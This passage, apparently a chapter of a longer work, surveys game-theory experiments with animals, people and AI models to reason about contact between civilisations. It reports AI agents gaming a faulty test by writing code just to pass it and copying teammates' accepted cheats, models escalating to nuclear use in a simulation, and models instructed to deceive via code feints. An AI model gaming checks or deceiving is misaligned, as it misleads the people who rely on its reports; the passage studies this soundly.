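Unequal offers are hard to interpret because nobody knows how much a player minds them. The problem is smaller in a game of pure competition, where one player's win is the other's loss. Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014), in *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, paired chimpanzee mothers with their offspring at linked touch screens. Each chimpanzee pressed a left or a right button. The Matcher won food if both had pressed the same side, and the Mismatcher won if they had pressed different sides.

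Suppose the Matcher gets three pieces of food for a match on the left and one for a match on the right. If the Mismatcher presses right with probability q, the Matcher can expect 3(1 − q) pieces from pressing left and q from pressing right. In equilibrium these must be equal, because otherwise the Matcher would always choose the better side and the Mismatcher could exploit that. They are equal when q is three quarters. So changing the Matcher's rewards should change how often the Mismatcher presses each button, even though the Mismatcher's own rewards stay the same. The Matcher should still press each button half the time.

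Across three games, the theory predicted that Mismatchers would press right 50, 75 and 80 per cent of the time. Chimpanzees in that role pressed right 50, 73 and 79 per cent of the time, and the Matchers pressed right about half the time. Martin and colleagues also had two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Bossou in Guinea, play one of the games without knowing the opponent's payoffs. The people's choices were about 13 percentage points from equilibrium on average, compared with 2 for the chimpanzees. The gap remained when the researchers counted only the chimpanzees' first 400 trials, as many as the people had played.

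The chimpanzees seem to have reached equilibrium by watching their opponents. They adjusted more strongly than people did to an opponent's recent choices. This comparison excludes the quarter of chimpanzee sessions in which an animal strongly favoured one side. Martin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees practise competition throughout their lives, while human children turn to cooperation through language. Differences between the procedures could also explain part of the gap between the species.

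Other animals do nearly as well. *Competitive and cooperative games for probing the neural basis of social decision-making* (Wang and Kwan, 2023) reviews similar experiments with macaques, rats, mice and pigeons. Macaques made predictable choices against a computer that ignored their habits, but became less predictable when the computer began to exploit those habits. Rats responded to stronger computer opponents in much the same way, and pigeons playing each other changed their choices when the payoffs changed. None played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, macaques too often chose the action that would have won the previous round.

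Of the animal experiments, these support the theory best, because they confirm predictions that someone relying on common sense would probably get wrong. Pigeons are also only distantly related to primates, and their brains have a different structure. But all these animals learned by playing many times with little to lose each time, whereas a civilisation deciding whether to strike its first neighbour has had no such practice.

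### Finding the better equilibrium

An assurance game is closer to the problem of first contact, since both players want the same outcome but may still fail to reach it. Brosnan, Parrish and colleagues (2011), in *Comparative Economics*, gave the same version of this game to capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and people. Each player handed the experimenter one of two tokens. If both handed over the "stag" token, each received four rewards. A "hare" token always brought one reward, and a player who chose stag when the other chose hare got nothing. The monkeys and apes received pieces of fruit, and the people received quarters and dollar bills.

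These are the payoffs of the earlier stag hunt in which a hare was worth 1, so stag is the better choice for a player with no idea what its partner will do. Stag is risk-dominant by the usual definition, although Brosnan and colleagues apply the term to hare because its reward is certain.

Nobody told the players the payoffs. The human players were told only that they would make decisions with coloured chips and might earn quarters, and they had to work out the rest over 40 rounds.

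| Players | Pairs | Pairs that mostly chose stag together |
|---|---|---|
| Capuchin monkeys | 6 | 1 |
| Chimpanzees in Texas | 10 | 0 |
| Chimpanzees in Georgia | 4 | 2 |
| People | 26 | 5 |

(People count as mostly choosing stag if they did so together in at least three quarters of rounds. For the other animals, the test was whether they did so more often than chance.)

Ten human pairs settled on hare. Six of the ten pairs in Texas learned to match each other's tokens but did not prefer the more valuable match. Both successful pairs in Georgia came from a group of four chimpanzees with long experience of laboratory tasks. One of these pairs still chose stag together 99 per cent of the time when a barrier hid their choices from each other.

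Eight of the human pairs never chose stag together, so they never found out what it was worth. They had found a choice that paid a little and stopped exploring, and fear or selfishness seems to have had little to do with it. This could be a serious problem for two civilisations that began by hiding from each other, because neither would learn the value of contact. Not knowing the payoff also weakens the experiment as a test of equilibrium selection, which assumes that players know what game they are playing.

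Only two of the 26 human pairs spoke, although all of them could have. Brosnan, Wilson and Beran (2012) found in a follow-up, *Old World Monkeys are More Similar to Humans than New World Monkeys*, that people could use language to turn the task into one where the players moved in sequence. They conclude that no single mechanism explains how different primates coordinate. Two species could therefore reach the same equilibrium for different reasons, and one might abandon it when the other would not.

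### Yeast that share sugar

Baker's yeast plays a game that biologists can measure, even though it has no nervous system. To feed on sucrose, a yeast cell makes an enzyme, invertase, which splits the sucrose into simpler sugars just outside the cell membrane. About 99 per cent of these sugars drift away and feed other cells. A cell that makes no invertase saves the resources needed to produce it and can still feed on the sugars that drift over from its neighbours.

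Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden mixed producers with these cheats in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast* (2009). Each type spread when it was rare, and mixtures that started with many or few producers moved towards the same balance. In a prisoner's dilemma, the cheats would always have grown faster and the producers would have died out. Rare producers spread because sugar is so scarce among cheats that even the 1 per cent a producer keeps gives it an advantage. Rare cheats spread because the producers around them supply plenty of sugar, and cheats don't use resources to make the enzyme.

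The payoffs rank in the same order as in the hawk–dove game, and the stable mixture of producers and cheats is what evolutionary game theory predicts. The experimenters could also reduce the share of producers by giving the cells less of a nutrient that the producers needed and the cheats could make for themselves, which increased the disadvantage of cooperating. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* (2024) describes cooperation spreading among microbes when the cooperators kept more of what they produced.

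Yeast is good evidence that the mathematics of equilibrium can apply without a human mind. But researchers created the cheats in the experiment by deleting the gene for the enzyme invertase. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, collected 110 wild strains and found that all of them produced invertase, so yeast may seldom play this game outside the laboratory. The same doubt applies to the games theorists write down for civilisations, where nobody can collect samples to check.

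### Fifteen small societies

Almost all the early experiments with people used university students. In 1996 Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game among the Machiguenga, who grow crops in small forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, and found that they offered much less than students did, about a quarter of the prize on average. A team of field researchers then took the game to fifteen small-scale societies in twelve countries, including foragers, herders and farmers. In all, 564 pairs played, each pair once and anonymously, for a prize of at least a day's wages.

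Henrich and colleagues found no society where people behaved as purely selfish players would, but the societies differed far more than groups of students do. According to Proctor and colleagues, the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered 58 per cent of the sum on average, while the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, made very low offers, which responders often refused. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half. Accepting a large gift there can oblige a person to repay it, so the payoff depended on more than the money offered.

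People tended to be more generous in societies where they bought and sold more in markets and where they gained more from working together in daily life. These two features explained a substantial part of the variation, while a person's own age, sex or wealth predicted little. Many players seem to have treated the unfamiliar game like a part of their daily life. Lamalera's whalers, for instance, regularly have to divide a large catch. Studies in richer countries are consistent with this, since children there tend to play selfishly at first and become more fair-minded up to the age of about 22.

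This variation supports the claim that human play reflects conditioning, if that means growing up with particular norms. It also makes "human nature" a poor basis for predicting what aliens would do, because humans don't all play even this simple game the same way. But fifteen societies is a small sample for separating the effects of markets from those of cooperation, and because different researchers worked at different sites, some of the variation may come from how they presented the game.

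### Punishing people who cooperate

A norm is more likely to last if people enforce it, and the ultimatum game allows only a crude kind of enforcement. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on a public goods game played by 1,120 students in sixteen cities, from Boston to Muscat. In each round, the members of a four-person group received 20 tokens each and decided how many to keep and how many to pay into a common project. For every token paid in, each of the four players received 0.4 tokens, no matter who had paid it.

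Each token a player contributes therefore costs that player 0.6 tokens and gives the other three a total of 1.2, which makes the game a four-player prisoner's dilemma. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps everything while the others contribute everything gets 44, and one who contributes everything while the others keep theirs gets 8.

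The students played ten rounds of this game and ten of a version in which players could punish each other after seeing what everyone had paid. Each token spent on punishment took three from the player punished. Players who wanted only tokens and knew which round was the last would never punish or pay, by the same backward reasoning as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In fact, players in every city punished others. In Boston, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens to punish someone who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they did. If three such players contributed everything to the project and a fourth contributed nothing, the fourth would lose about 25 tokens to punishment. That would reduce the reward for free riding from 44 tokens to about 19, below the 32 for cooperating, and so turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

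In other cities, many players also punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham but common in places such as Muscat and Athens. Punishing cooperators lowers the reward for cooperation, so it can cancel the effect of punishing free riders. Cities' average contributions ranged from 29 to 90 per cent of the tokens, and were lower where antisocial punishment was more common.

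Revenge was probably one cause of antisocial punishment. Across the sixteen cities taken together, players punished cooperators more after being fined in the previous round. They did not know who had fined them, but could guess that it was someone who had contributed more than they had. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law. The economist Herbert Gintis connected its absence with democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China had relatively little antisocial punishment despite scoring poorly on measures of democracy.

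The players in these cities were of similar age and class, and they played by the same rules for the same rewards in tokens, so the differences between cities must come mainly from what players wanted besides tokens and what they expected of each other. The result is a warning to anyone who hopes that a powerful civilisation could keep the peace by punishing attackers. Punishment helped where players directed it at free riders, but it could leave a group no more cooperative than without punishment if players also used it against cooperators.

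### War and peace between neighbouring groups

All these experiments involved individuals, mostly from the same community. Contact between civilisations would be contact between groups, and chimpanzees treat members of other groups very differently from members of their own. Michael Wilson and colleagues combined decades of records from eighteen chimpanzee and four bonobo communities in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts* (2014). They counted 152 known or suspected killings by chimpanzees and one suspected killing by bonobos. About two thirds of the chimpanzee killings were attacks on members of other communities, and the attackers typically outnumbered the victim eight to one.

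Chimpanzees that kill their neighbours may gain a good deal. The Ngogo community in Uganda killed at least 21 neighbours over about ten years and then enlarged its territory by 22 per cent. Brian Wood and colleagues reported in 2025 that its females had 37 infants in the three years after the expansion, compared with 15 in the three years before. The share of infants that died before the age of three fell from 41 to 8 per cent. This is one community, and something else may have improved at the same time. But if land and safety account for the change, the chimpanzees attacked because victory was worth more to them than peace and, at eight against one, carried little risk. They were therefore not in a Hobbesian trap. Strong civilisations in Ou's simulation attacked weak ones under similar conditions.

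Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and their groups often meet without fighting. For *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (2023), Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck followed 31 adults from two groups at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for two years. Bonobos from different groups groomed each other, shared food and formed alliances. Those that cooperated most within their own group were also the most likely to cooperate with outsiders, and they chose outsiders who were cooperative themselves. Samuni and Surbeck conclude that this kind of cooperation can arise without social norms.

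A generally gentle temperament does not explain the peace between bonobo groups. Maud Mouginot and colleagues found in 2024 that male bonobos attacked other males in their own group nearly three times as often as male chimpanzees did. Ultimatum games also do not predict which species will make war. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano mention an earlier experiment that found no difference between chimpanzees and bonobos, and both species usually took the larger share. A selfish player can live peacefully beside its neighbours if it benefits from peace. Many primatologists think bonobos have more reliable food than chimpanzees do, which would make neighbours less of a threat, but this remains a hypothesis.

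Human societies both fight and cooperate with their neighbours. In *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships* (2021), Douglas Fry and colleagues compared sixteen peace systems with thirty other societies. Peace systems are clusters of neighbouring societies that do not make war on each other, such as the tribes of the Upper Xingu in Brazil, the Iroquois Confederacy and the Nordic countries. They scored higher than the other societies on shared identity, ties such as trade and marriage, dependence on each other, and leaders who worked for peace. They also had stronger norms, values and rituals opposed to war, which were the best predictors in a statistical analysis of whether a society belonged to a peace system.

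The study is good evidence that lasting peace between armed neighbours is possible without a world government. It is weaker evidence that norms create the peace, since neighbours may well develop peaceful rituals after they stop fighting. A peace system's norms may also apply only within its borders. The Iroquois nations kept the peace with each other for generations while they fought wars with outsiders. Most of the ties that Fry and colleagues describe also need regular contact. Two civilisations that had just detected each other would lack it, as did many of the peoples who met in colonial first contacts.

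### A small sample of minds

Chimpanzees and bonobos separated only one or two million years ago, yet their groups treat neighbours in opposite ways. If relations between groups can change so much within one branch of the primates, it is hard to see how anyone could infer an alien species' attitude to its neighbours from human wars or from the behaviour of bonobos.

Testing more animals would add less evidence than their number suggests, because animals are related. Suppose every pair of results in a sample of n has a correlation of ρ. The sample average is then about as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. If ρ were one half, sixteen results would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of results would be equivalent to more than two. Nobody knows the right value of ρ for minds on Earth. It is presumably high for people in different cities, who belong to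 one species, and lower for pigeons and primates, though even yeast shares a distant ancestor with humans.

The experiments also exclude some animals. Of the 24 apes that began Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano's study, nine reached the final test, because the others could not learn the task or had no suitable partner. Proctor and colleagues included only chimpanzees that had first shown a preference for the larger reward. This screening is sensible because an animal that doesn't understand a game cannot show how its species plays it. But it favours animals that are easy for humans to train and that want what humans can offer.

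Human-like intelligence gives an even smaller sample, as it has appeared only once on Earth. Dornhaus argues in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"* that learning, tool use and predicting the behaviour of social partners have evolved many times and are probably common on planets with complex life. She is much less confident about language and abstract thought, and suggests that the human brain may be an exaggerated ornament that evolved, like the peacock's tail, because it impressed mates. Whether a species evolves a particular skill depends on its whole way of life, including its food and predators, and on unpredictable accidents. For example, sticklebacks that live near lake bottoms learn landmarks well, while those in open water, which has few reliable landmarks, have not evolved the skill.

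If Dornhaus is right, aliens may well be able to learn an equilibrium as pigeons do, but their payoffs could be almost anything. The possibilities are somewhat narrower for a species that can send signals or weapons between stars, because it presumably has to organise very large numbers of individuals. On Earth, people organise in large numbers through norms that cover strangers, while ants do so mainly among close relatives. A civilisation organised as ants are might be entirely peaceful at home and have no custom for dealing with outsiders.

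## Do artificial minds play as people do?

All the animals in those experiments are related to humans, however distantly. Artificial minds are the only others that anyone can test, but not all of them are independent of people. A language model learns by predicting human writing, including a great deal about war, bargaining and game theory, and its makers then train it to give answers that people prefer. If it plays like a person, it may have learned to do so from people. An agent trained by self-play learns a game by playing against copies of itself and may never see a human move. Its play is better evidence of how minds that developed without humans would behave, although people still choose the game and define winning.

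### Language models in repeated games

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had three OpenAI models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) play 1,224 games of ten rounds each. The prompts gave only the payoffs and the history of play, and labelled the two options neutrally as F and J. The models scored well in prisoner's dilemmas and poorly in games where the two players needed to choose the same option but preferred different ones.

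GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma because it mostly defected. When a simple program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Game theory predicts that players will defect in every round if both know which round is the last, so GPT-4 was closer to the prediction than people usually are. But when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating in the third round.

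The failures of coordination came from a different weakness, which was that GPT-4 didn't act on its own predictions. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to spend an evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. People who play repeatedly tend to take turns. Against a program that alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option and scored fewer points as a result, even though by the fifth round it could predict the alternation correctly if asked. When Akata and colleagues made it state a prediction before each choice, it began taking turns in the sixth round. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this kind of prompt also made human partners more likely to believe they were playing with a person.

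Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments with no known last round. Language models played each other and simple hand-written strategies, such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Each match had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament, and the models knew this number. Successful strategies gained copies in the next phase, and unsuccessful ones died out.

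Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Let d be the chance of another round. Against a player who responds to any defection by defecting for ever, cooperating yields an expected total of 3/(1 − d) and defecting yields 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good when d is one half or more. The threat of permanent defection can therefore sustain cooperation when each round has a 10 or 25 per cent chance of being the last, but not when the chance is 75 per cent.

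Google's Gemini models adapted to their opponents, exploiting players that always cooperated and retaliating against those that defected. OpenAI's models went on cooperating even in hostile conditions, and in one tournament Gemini drove them to extinction. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving of the three in the final tournament and still outscored OpenAI's model.

Payne and Alloui-Cros call these differences strategic fingerprints, but results from newer models suggest that they don't last. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games, for a total of 826,990 decisions. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash.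 OpenAI's models had seemed trusting before, but GPT-5 Nano was the least cooperative model tested. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most, at 71.5 per cent. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot versions of the game.

The models differed much less in games of competition and coordination. In matching pennies, for example, they came close to equilibrium, as the chimpanzees did.

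Ten-round games also showed that it can be hard to tell one kind of cooperator from another. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds, so a partner would have had little warning that it would never cooperate in the tenth, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people.

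Models that learn from human writing don't necessarily play as people do. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with people whose partners kept changing. The people cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, and several of the models more than 80 per cent. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found no model within the human range of 20 to 50 per cent. Some of Affonso's models do fall within it, so the result probably depends on the set-up. The benchmark also included a public goods game with punishment. The option to punish usually raises people's contributions, but it lowered the final contributions of four of the nine models that could be compared.

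Affonso found that an AI model's maker predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. If this holds for designed minds in general, how cooperative they are will depend heavily on who builds them, and two equally intelligent machines could treat a stranger in opposite ways.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested models in a situation closer to that of two armed civilisations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident made an action more extreme than the leader had intended, and only that leader knew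 it was an accident. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all.

Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. In every game about a shift in power, a model argued for acting before the balance changed, which is the reasoning behind preventive war. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident had escalated a choice by GPT-5.2.

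GPT-5.2 could look peaceful or dangerous depending on whether a game had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. When it played itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in forty turns. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight games.

These results are weak evidence that intelligent minds tend towards war, because the rules rewarded escalation. The side that acted more aggressively in a turn gained territory from the other, and a large enough lead won the game. Equal restraint left the balance unchanged, which did not help a side that was behind. These rules made the game much closer to a pure contest than to an assurance game. In some of the instructions, a leader was also told that the opportunity might not come again.

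To the question of whether the models were just imitating the Cold War, Payne replies that they played very differently from one another when given the same instructions. That is a good answer about their differences, but it doesn't explain what they had in common, such as the refusal to concede anything. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. A follow-up, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), notes that all the games were in English and asks whether prompts in other languages would lead to more restraint.

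### An agent that never saw a human move

Self-play avoids the problem of human text. The clearest example comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players move at the same time, and none can do well for long without help from others. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they must show through their moves whom they intend to support.

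In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, it became better than the best human players. They then trained another DORA agent for the full game. An agent that had learned from human games did extremely badly when it played with six copies of this DORA, and a single DORA did badly when it played with six agents that had learned from human games.

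In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least a certain average result, whatever the opponent does. If there are several equilibria, it doesn't matter which of them each player has learned. An agent can therefore train alone and then play strangers safely. This guarantee disappears with seven players, or with two players who can both gain from cooperating. A strategy that works very well among players with the same expectations may then do poorly among players with different ones.

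Bakhtin and colleagues call this the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has more than one equilibrium. The evidence isn't conclusive, because their training method is certain to reach an equilibrium only in special cases such as two-player contests. It still supports the view that a group's history affects which equilibrium it plays. Both groups in the full game were skilled, knew the rules and wanted the same thing, but they had learned different ways of playing together.

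Later researchers solved the problem by reintroducing human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a method in which an agent searches for strong moves but is penalised for straying too far from what a person would probably do. Such agents predict human moves at least as well as agents that only imitate people, and they play much better. However, the method needs a large record of human games, and two civilisations that had just detected each other would have no such record of each other's play.

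### How conventions and cheating spread

If expectations come from a shared history, groups of artificial agents should be able to develop their own. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with four language models. In a typical run, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if they picked the same letter and lost points otherwise. Each agent could see the results of its last five meetings, but its instructions didn't mention a larger group.

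Every group settled on a single letter. Three of the four models did so within about fifteen rounds, and groups of 200 also reached agreement. Early successes made some letters more common and further meetings reinforced them, so the groups could agree without a focal point and without any agent trying to create a group-wide convention.

In games with only two letters, agents that individually showed no preference at first still favoured one letter as a group. They responded unevenly to mixed experience. In one case, agents with a certain record of successes and failures chose the favoured letter 85 per cent of the time, while agents with the mirror image of that record chose the other letter only 45 per cent of the time. Testing a single member of a society may therefore fail to reveal what the society will do. When Ashery and colleagues added enough agents that always used a rival letter,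 the whole group switched. Fewer were needed to replace a convention that the group had been less inclined to adopt.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a rule that agents had some reason to break, unlike a convention about letters, which they lose nothing by following. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test, and the agent could report the problem instead. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

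Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could look at a record of their teammates' work. Of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid compares this to the way people follow what they see others do, especially when others seem to approve.

Another explanation is that the record gave agents a method they would not have found themselves. The experiments support both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so approval mattered. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents that saw them still cheated. Cheating is a norm only if agents copy it because it was approved, rather than because it is a useful trick.

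Vaid also put one permanent cheater into each of twelve networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent within three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, compared with 20 per cent if the cheat had no label.

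The habit did not last long without memory. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all of them followed the rule. In another experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more than twice as likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70 against 32 per cent), but the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

Models also differed in how easily they followed a bad example. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so how often a model copies cheats may depend on the task as well as on which company made the model.

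### Programs that read each other

The players so far had to judge each other by words and actions, but two programs could read each other's code before choosing. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that this changes the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code and then makes the player's choice. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

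Take the payoffs from the tournaments (3 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual attack, and 5 and 0 if only one attacks), and suppose that both players submit this program:

```
Read the other program's code.
If it is identical to this code, hold back.
Otherwise, attack.
```

The two programs have identical code, so both hold back and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program attacks, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so letting the programs read each other's code makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and care only about themselves. Restraint isn't guaranteed, though. Two programs that always attack are also an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would still be attacked.

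The program is also fragile. An extra space in one copy would make both copies attack, even though they would still work in exactly the same way. To cooperate, two species that had never communicated would have to write the same program in the same language, character for character.

One repair is to look for a proof of what the other program will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It searches all proofs up to a certain length and cooperates only if it finds one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DupocBot by defecting while it cooperates.

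The outcome is less obvious when two DupocBots meet, since each holds back only if it finds a proof that the other will. Let G be the statement that both hold back. If there were a short enough proof of G, both programs would find it and hold back, so G would be true. This reasoning can be formalized within the proof system, so the system can prove that if G has a proof, then G is true. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So a proof of G exists. In 2022 Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that the argument still works when the search has a limit, provided the limit is high enough.

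DupocBot can therefore cooperate with programs that look nothing like it. But it will attack a peaceful program that is too complicated for it to prove anything about, which could be a serious problem if the other program is a mind.

Another repair is for a program to run the other program and copy what it does. Two programs that both try this never finish, because each must simulate the other simulating it, and so on. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed that each program hold back without running the other in a small share of cases, say 5 per cent. Every chain of simulations then eventually ends, after about twenty steps on average, and two such programs always hold back against each other. A program that always attacks one of them gets 5 in one case out of twenty and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, much less than the 3 it would get by holding back.

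At first, these ideas worked poorly in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models have made such analysis easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to read 239 strategies and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with gibberish.

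In one experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for repeated games and revised them after seeing the opponent's previous program. Some copies were told to deceive, and they wrote feints into their code but did not score much better than their opponents. This is mildly encouraging, though an error rate of 12 per cent would matter a great deal if one mistake could be fatal.

Players may be able to cooperate without knowing everything about their opponents. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that get only partial information about them. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, the more the programs could learn, the more cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and the more cooperation evolved.

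Signals that the other player is similar can sometimes be enough to lead language models to cooperate, according to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), models played copies of themselves and were scored on a scale where 0 is the worst Nash equilibrium and 1 is the best joint result. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 in the prisoner's dilemma, but any score above 0 there means cooperation that no Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game allows. Copies that reason alike tend to choose alike, and evidential decision theory would recommend taking this into account.

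### Which predictions need closed minds

Several arguments for expecting conflict depend on each side being able to hide what it will do or change its mind later. People usually can, but this may not be true of artificial minds that can show their code.

| Prediction | Why it holds for closed minds | What readable code could change |
|---|---|---|
| Both players attack in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma | Neither choice can depend on the other | Each can hold back on condition that the other does |
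| A declaration of peace proves nothing | An attacker would say the same | The code shows whether the speaker would attack |
| A rising power cannot promise to stay moderate | It can break the promise once it is strong | It can submit to a program that it cannot rewrite |
| Nobody believes a threat that would be costly to carry out | The victim can back down when the time comes | Retaliation can be automatic |

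In the earlier example of preventive war, a program that enforced the peaceful division would remove the reason to fight, as long as nobody could alter the program in the second period.

Other predictions would still hold. Players that can read each other may have several equilibria to choose from, as with the two programs that always attack. Reading each other also does not help if one side is so strong that it prefers war to peace even when the other fights back, because no program could offer it anything better than victory. The chimpanzees that outnumbered their victims may have had this preference.

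Players that can read each other's code can even gain from aggression. In the hawk–dove game, a player does best to retreat if it reads that its opponent is irreversibly committed to fighting, so the first player to commit wins the prize. If both commit before reading the other's code, they fight. In games like matching pennies, a player loses every time if its opponent can read its next move, so it does better to keep some choices random and secret.

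The greatest difficulty for distant civilisations is knowing whether the code another civilisation shares is the code it follows. When two programs run on one computer, the machine runs exactly the code that each has read. A civilisation that received another's code by radio could study it, prove theorems about it and even run a copy, but it still couldn't tell whether the senders obeyed it. An attacker would have good reason to send a peaceful program, just as it would to declare peace.

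## How could a dominant civilisation's norms change what the others should do?

A civilisation that cannot check whether another obeys the code it sends must still estimate what the other will do, and norms can change that estimate. The theorems still hold, but their results depend on payoffs and expectations, and a civilisation powerful enough to attract everyone's attention could alter both. It could make attacks less likely, reduce the payoff from attacking, or show the others which of two equilibria to expect.

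We can also illustrate these effects with the assurance game used for the Hobbesian trap. Peace is worth 10 to each side, an easy victory 8, mutual attack 2, and being attacked while holding back −20. Without a norm, a civilisation should attack if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 1/12, or about 8 per cent.

### Changing what civilisations expect

If a civilisation has a 20 per cent chance of being attacked, holding back is worth 10 − 30 × 0.2 = 4 on average and attacking is worth 8 − 6 × 0.2 = 6.8, so it should attack. If the chance falls to 5 per cent, holding back is worth 8.5 and attacking 7.7, so it should hold back, even though its preferences and weapons haven't changed.

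A norm can have this effect even if some civilisations don't follow it. If followers never attack and the others attack 20 per cent of the time, the overall risk of attack is 5 per cent when three quarters of civilisations follow the norm. Even 58 per cent following it would be just about enough to bring the risk down to the critical level.

Civilisations that attack out of fear give others more reason to fear attack, so a small drop in the number of aggressors can prevent a panic. In the earlier example, aggressors made up 5 per cent of civilisations, just enough to alarm the nervous minority and then everyone else. If a norm had restrained two of every five aggressors, the risk would have been 3 per cent and the panic would never have started. But the norm would have to be in place before the panic. Once everyone attacks, everyone is right to expect attack, and restraining a few aggressors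 makes no difference.

An aggressor can also claim to follow the norm, just as it can declare peace, so the expectation that a civilisation will follow it has to rest on how followers have behaved or on what they would lose by breaking it.

### Changing what an attack costs

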